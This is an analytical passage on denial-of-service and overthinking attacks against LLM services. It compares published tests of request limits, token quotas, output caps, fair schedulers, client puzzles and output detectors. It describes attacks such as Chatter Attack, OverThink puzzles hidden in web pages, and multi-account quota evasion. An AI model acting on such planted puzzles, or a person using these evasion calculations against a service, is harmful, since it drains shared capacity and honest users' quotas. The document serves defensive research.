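A spending cap limits a deployer's financial losses, but an attacker who uses up the budget takes the service offline. Providers and deployers therefore also use defences from the web and the cloud, such as request limits, traffic filters and automatic scaling. Each relies on an assumption about how many resources a request uses or how attackers behave, and several of these assumptions are false for LLM services.

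### One test of many defences

Miao and colleagues tested many of these defences on a server that ran a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on one Nvidia A800 GPU. A request arrived every two to four seconds for 50 minutes. Nine in ten were light requests from 200 honest accounts, and the rest were Chatter Attack requests, which make a model generate long passages questioning its own reasoning. The attacker had 20 accounts and five IP addresses.

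| Condition | Requests running at once | KV cache in use | Wait for first token | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 2.2 | 0.1% | 22 ms | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defence | 17.4 | 17.3% | 40 ms | 60.3 |
| Output cap of 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 3.0% | 30 ms | 71.3 |
| Request and token limits per account | 16.4 | 16.3% | 43 ms | 56.0 |
| Larger batches | 13.9 | 13.1% | 39 ms | 58.3 |
| Priority for accounts with a good record | 15.6 | 14.0% | 27 ms | 56.3 |
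| Stopping suspicious answers early | 26.0 | 43.8% | 68 ms | 44.2 |
| Blocking addresses, attacker uses one | 7.4 | 7.6% | 37 ms | 60.1 |
| Blocking addresses, attacker changes them | 19.3 | 18.7% | 44 ms | 52.9 |
| Filter for unnatural prompts | 11.0 | 11.3% | 39 ms | 58.8 |
| Detector of repeated text | 9.1 | 9.2% | 40 ms | 58.6 |
| Second model that judges the reasoning | 6.2 | 5.9% | 31 ms | 67.5 |

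The longest average wait was 68 milliseconds, and the cache was never close to full. None of these averages would count as denial of service if the deployer had promised a first word within two seconds. The table is better evidence of the extra load on the server than of how well each defence protects users.

Some of the differences probably don't come from the defences. The repeated-text detector triggered only three account bans of ten minutes each. The attacker sent about 100 requests in total, so if the 20 accounts took equal turns, each sent one about every ten minutes. Three bans would then have blocked about three requests, yet the number of running requests fell by almost half.

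Stopping suspicious answers early appeared to make the attack more damaging. Miao and colleagues attribute this to new attack requests taking up the freed capacity. But attack requests arrived at the same rate in every run, so ending some of them early should have reduced the load. Only large differences in the table deserve much weight, and even those need an explanation of how the defence could have caused them.

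### Request limits

A limit on requests per minute controls load well only if requests need similar amounts of computation. Li and colleagues give ten requests per minute as a typical limit for a commercial LLM service. That would stop a simple flood of requests, but one user could stay within the limit and still occupy a whole GPU by sending requests that need a lot of computation.

The H100 in the earlier examples can store about 500,000 tokens. A request with a 16,000-token answer holds about 8,000 on average, so 62 such requests fill the memory. With Ramani and Tantawi's constants, each answer then takes nine and a half minutes, and the attacker can keep the memory full by sending seven requests a minute. If 100 honest users each send one ordinary request a minute, with 410 output tokens, the attacker sends less than 7% of the requests but asks for 73% of the output.

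The attacker in Miao and colleagues' study stayed even further below the request limit. Each account was allowed 20 requests a minute but sent about one every ten minutes, so the limit had no effect on the attack.

A request limit is more useful with an output cap. A client limited to ten requests a minute and 1,000 output tokens per request can't generate more than 10,000 output tokens a minute, whatever the prompts contain.

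### Token quotas

Long answers use up more of a tokens-per-minute quota than short ones. Such a quota relies on tokens being a fair measure of work, which they roughly are within one model but may not be when a service routes each request to either a cheap model or an expensive one. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that adds a short prefix to requests so that such a service sends them to the expensive model, which raised costs by up to eight times on the marketplace OpenRouter. A quota in dollars would reflect that increase even where a quota in tokens might not.

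A quota also has to deal with answers whose length nobody knows in advance. Suppose an account may use 10,000 output tokens a minute, enough for 24 ordinary answers, and the output cap is 8,192. The service can handle this in several ways:

- It can reserve the full 8,192 tokens when a request arrives and return the unused part later. The account can then run only one request at a time, even if every answer is short.
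- It can charge for each answer when it ends. An attacker can then start 20 requests at once and receive up to 163,840 tokens, more than 16 minutes' allowance, before the service records any of them.
- It can count tokens as they appear and stop at the limit. This keeps to the quota but cuts off answers halfway, after the GPU has already done the work.

A service could also reserve a predicted length and correct it later.

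Miao and colleagues also tested a quota of 10,000 tokens a minute per account. They report that each attack request used about 10,000 to 15,000 output tokens. Spread over ten minutes, that is at most 1,500 tokens a minute per account, so this quota also did little. Even a quota of 1,000 tokens a minute would have allowed the 20 accounts 20,000 in total, and the attack used only 20,000 to 30,000. The effectiveness of quotas therefore depends on how well a service stops one person from opening many accounts.

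Token quotas also count usage against whoever sends the request. When a puzzle hidden in a web page makes a model generate extra reasoning tokens, those tokens count against the user whose assistant read the page. That user may then reach the limit, while the attacker uses no quota because they never sent a request.

### Output caps and reasoning budgets

An output cap is the only limit that applies to every request, regardless of sender or purpose. Setting one means assuming that no legitimate answer needs to be longer than the cap.

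Lowering the cap saves more memory than money. The bill for output rises in proportion to its length m. Memory use depends on both how much a request stores and how long it stores it. If each token takes t seconds and the input is short, the total is about

memory use over time = t × m²/2

Halving the output length halves the charge for output but cuts this total to a quarter. In Miao and colleagues' test, halving the output cap from 16,384 tokens reduced the number of running requests by nearly two-thirds and cache use by more than four-fifths. Both drops are in the direction the formula predicts, and shorter passes may have added to them.

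The same 8,192-token cap would interfere with difficult work while still letting an attack triple token use on other tasks. It is less than a third of the 25,000 tokens that OpenAI advises new users to leave for reasoning and output. Without any attack, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 5,980 tokens on Terminal Bench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Answer lengths vary widely, so some of these answers would probably exceed the cap. On GDPval, a set of tasks from real jobs, the attack raised the average from 1,888 tokens to 5,703, which is still below the cap.

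A deployer can set different token caps for different jobs. A shop's chatbot rarely needs more than 1,000 tokens, but a coding assistant may need 30 times as many. For agents, the host can set a separate budget for each step of a task. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026) estimates such budgets from ordinary runs, separately for each model and type of task, so an operator who changes models would have to estimate them again.

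Another approach is to make the model reason more briefly. Miao and colleagues tested two instructions to be concise, CCoT and CoD, as well as PD³F, a system that monitors the output budget. The results below are for school mathematics questions on the 7-billion-weight model.

| Condition | Average output tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 424 | 99% |
| Attack, no defence | 13,346 | 70% |
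| Attack with CCoT | 7,809 | 25% |
| Attack with CoD | 5,088 | 35% |
| Attack with PD³F | 6,698 | 56% |

All three defences shortened the output, but even the best left it 12 times as long as normal. They also made correct answers less common. Miao and colleagues don't report accuracy with these defences when there is no attack, which a provider would need to know before applying them to everyone. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues point out that many methods for shortening output are designed for efficiency rather than security. A method that works well when a model gives needlessly long answers on its own may fail when an attacker has searched for a prompt that prolongs them.

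### Fair scheduling

A scheduler can also let long answers run but make heavy users wait. Older networks often did this by giving each sender an equal share of a link. An LLM scheduler has to divide capacity by tokens rather than requests, because two users with the same number of requests can cause very different amounts of work.

Ying Sheng and colleagues proposed an influential method, the Virtual Token Counter, in 2023. The scheduler keeps a running total for each customer:

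1. When the batch has room, the scheduler finds the waiting customer with the lowest total and admits that customer's oldest request.
2. It adds the number of input tokens to the customer's total.
3. After each pass, it adds two for every output token the customer has just received, since output costs more to produce.
4. When a customer returns after a break, it raises their total to at least the lowest total among those waiting. Otherwise people could save up credit while idle and then claim the whole server.

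The scheduler counts tokens as they appear, so it doesn't need to predict how long an answer will be. Output tokens count double, so an ordinary request with 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens adds 5,850 + 2 × 410 = 6,670 to the user's total. A short prompt with a 16,000-token answer adds about 32,000. If an attacker and an honest user both always have requests waiting, the honest user gets nearly five ordinary requests for each long one. When nobody else is waiting, the attacker can use the spare capacity, which a fixed quota would leave idle.

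This fairness holds only over longer periods. Let M be the number of tokens that fit in memory. For two customers who always have requests waiting, the service they receive can differ by at most

2 × the larger of (longest input, 2 × M)

On the H100, M is about 500,000, so the limit is two million units, or a million output tokens. At the 3,400 tokens per second in the earlier example, that is about five minutes of the GPU's entire output. The gap can be this large because the original algorithm doesn't interrupt running requests. An attacker who arrives when the server is quiet can fill its memory, and everyone else must wait for the attacker's requests to finish.

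Later schedulers changed what they count. FairServe (2024) adjusts the count to suit the application and avoids stopping a user partway through a multi-step task. Deficit Longest Prefix Match (2025) favours requests whose opening text is already cached, as long as the customer has allowance left.

Li and colleagues tested a stricter scheduler based on the Virtual Token Counter. After a request had generated a fixed number of tokens, such as 1,024, the scheduler interrupted it, saved its state and sent it to the back of the queue. An ordinary answer would finish in its first turn, while one with 16,000 tokens would need 16 turns. In the test, a server running a 70-billion-parameter model on eight Ascend 910B chips received ten attack prompts a minute. Without a defence the service eventually collapsed, but the scheduler kept it running when the attack came from one user.

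Honest users with long tasks also had to wait for repeated turns. The interruptions need not waste much computing power. Even if the H100 discarded the cache each time and recomputed it, 15 restarts would add less than three seconds to a 16,000-token answer, so most of the delay would come from waiting. At one point, however, Li and colleagues write that the scheduler ends a request that reaches the limit. If so, the scheduler acted partly as an output cap, and the test doesn't show how well fair sharing works alone.

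They also warn that several attackers at once can still congest the queue. Sharing by account explains why. If an attacker with k accounts competes with n busy honest accounts, the attacker's fair share is

k / (n + k)

Under fair scheduling, an attacker competing with 20 honest accounts gets about 5% of the service with one account and half with 20 accounts. Fair scheduling still seems the best defence against one customer slowing down the rest, but the provider needs reliable information about who its customers are.

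### Automatic scaling

Adding more machines works only if they are available quickly and the owner can afford them. Ordinary web servers are easy to rent by the minute, but GPUs large enough for an LLM are scarcer, and a new one can't help until it has loaded the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's shortage of capacity in early 2025 partly to underestimating how much computing R1's reasoning would need.

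If more machines are available, the attack increases the deployer's bill instead of the waiting time. In the H100 example, each account that sends seven long requests a minute would make the deployer rent about one more GPU. Yo-yo attacks are also possible, and capping the number of machines again lowers the bill but makes users wait longer.

Miao and colleagues tried a cheaper alternative, raising the maximum batch size from 256 requests to as many as 512. This could hardly have helped, because only about 17 requests were running at once. Raising the limit also adds no memory, so it wouldn't help a server whose cache is full.

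### Client puzzles

Unlike SYN cookies, client puzzles (also called proof of work) make sending a request take more computation, because the client must try many hashes before the server starts work. This defence works only if a puzzle can be hard enough to deter attackers but easy enough for everyone else.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's price, 16,000 output tokens cost $0.64. If a processor core costs five cents an hour to rent and can try ten million hashes a second, a puzzle that costs $0.64 to solve would take about 13 hours, or roughly 460 billion attempts. The service can't tell in advance which prompts will lead to long answers, so it would have to set the same puzzle for everyone. Even a puzzle that costs only 1.6 cents to solve, the output charge for an ordinary request, would take about 20 minutes.

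Attackers may also be able to solve puzzles much faster than honest users. A machine built to mine Bitcoin computes around 200 trillion hashes a second, so it could solve the 13-hour puzzle in about three milliseconds if the puzzle used the same hash function. Puzzles that need a lot of memory reduce this advantage, but they still take longest on cheap phones. In *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work* (2004), Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton found a similar problem with email, where a puzzle hard enough to deter spammers would also have stopped many legitimate senders.

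A service could instead require a new, smaller puzzle after every 1,000 tokens, so that longer answers would require more work from the sender. But charging per token already makes longer answers more expensive, without wasting electricity. Neither method would deter an attacker who hides a problem for the model in a web page, because other people send the requests that make the model work on it. Client puzzles make more sense when somebody opens an account, since a ten-minute puzzle is a small nuisance once but adds up for someone who wants thousands of accounts.

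### Filters and detectors

Traffic filters look for unusually many requests or requests with an unusual form. Chatter Attack requests arrive slowly, so counting them does little to detect the attack. In Miao and colleagues' test, the server blocked an internet address for ten minutes after three answers in a row exceeded 5,000 tokens. This worked fairly well when the attacker used one address, but not when the attacker used five. The rule could also block an office where several people share an address and ask hard questions.

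The prefixes look like gibberish, so a filter that rejected prompts with high perplexity caught some of them. Such a filter would be much less useful against OverThink, whose hidden puzzles are in ordinary English.

Other detectors examine the output. One flagged an answer if more than half of its four-token sequences were repeats, or if compression shrank it to less than a tenth of its size. It flagged only ten answers, because the model kept reworking its reasoning in new words. Such a detector is suited to catching a model stuck on one phrase, but overthinking resembles normal reasoning. Another detector, which used a separate language model to classify reasoning as excessive, missed up to 65.6% of the attacks.

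Both detectors acted only after the model had finished its answer, when the GPU had already done the work. An account lost access after three flagged answers, so at the judge's highest miss rate, an attacker could expect to send almost nine requests and use roughly 90,000 to 130,000 tokens before a ban.

Li and colleagues' detector checked for repeated four-token sequences while the model was generating its answer, but the server still collapsed after dozens of attack prompts. The detector also slowed every user's answers from the start because it had to inspect all output.

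Neither team reports a false-positive rate, the share of honest answers that a detector wrongly flags. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, a heavy user would lose access after about 300 requests on average. The check on how fast an agent's history grows rarely interrupted ordinary sessions, but it doesn't assess reasoning. Attackers may also cause false alarms on purpose. Iyer and colleagues list attacks that deny service by making a safety filter reject harmless requests.

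### Why the results are hard to compare

Li and colleagues found that an output cap of 1,024 tokens barely helped, while Miao and colleagues found that a cap of 8,192 removed most of the extra load. The caps don't explain the difference, because Miao and colleagues' server was exposed to more attack output. It received about two attack requests a minute, which could produce about 16,000 tokens, while Li and colleagues' ten a minute could produce at most 10,240. Miao and colleagues' server also had a much better GPU and ran vLLM, whereas Li and colleagues used four old consumer cards and Transformers, a general-purpose library.

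Shared benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, could reduce this problem. Iyer and colleagues sorted the attacks in 932 papers into a grid of four goals and six methods, then checked which of the 24 combinations six public benchmarks covered. The benchmarks covered at most six combinations, and none tested attacks on availability. They mostly score whether a model produces harmful text or takes a harmful action, so an attack that gives a correct answer at 46 times the usual cost would look like a success for the model.

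Such a benchmark may exist outside the six in the audit. The audit cites BenchOverflow, which measures how ordinary prompts lead to excessive output, but as evidence of an attack rather than as one of the six. Still, *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a September 2026 paper on web security, also lists standard benchmarks for resource exhaustion as future work.

Iyer and colleagues propose recording tokens, response time, cost and correctness together, along with the attacker's budget and the defender's capacity. The two main tests of defences report only some of these:

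| What to record | Miao and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's budget | About two requests a minute, 20 accounts | Ten requests a minute |
| Defender's capacity | One A800 GPU, 7 billion weights | Eight Ascend 910B chips, 70 billion weights |
| Response time | Yes | Yes |
| Tokens per request under each defence | No | No |
| Cost under each defence | No | No |
| Correct answers for honest users | No | No |

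Correctness matters because a defence can always reduce the load by refusing work. A useful benchmark would therefore also need legitimate requests of realistic length. The legitimate traffic in Miao and colleagues' test was light, so the test could not measure how many long answers a cap would cut off.

### What OWASP's combination leaves uncovered

OWASP's 2026 entry on unbounded consumption recommends combining spending caps with controls that count tokens, according to Invicti's summary. Token limits restrict how fast one account can spend, and a spending cap limits the total if the attacker has many accounts or a stolen key.

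Neither directly protects the memory that users share. In the Fill and Squeeze attack, hostile requests cost less than a dollar per run and still delayed other users by many seconds. The attack on expert routing needs only one output token per request. OWASP's 2025 entry partly covers this gap by recommending that providers prevent any single user or request from taking too many resources, limit queued actions, and keep part of the service running under heavy load. A provider could do this with a fair scheduler and an output cap that tightens only when memory runs short. The entry doesn't specify how strict these limits should be.

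The entry's advice to hide token probabilities would hinder Chatter Attack's black-box search but not ThinkTrap, which needs only the length of each answer.

The combination of defences works least well when the attack arrives through an honest user's request. If a planted puzzle or a hostile tool makes an assistant do useless work, token limits restrict the victim, and a spending cap may shut down the victim's service. Limits in the agent's host application can stop a session sooner, but the service still has no attacker's account to block.
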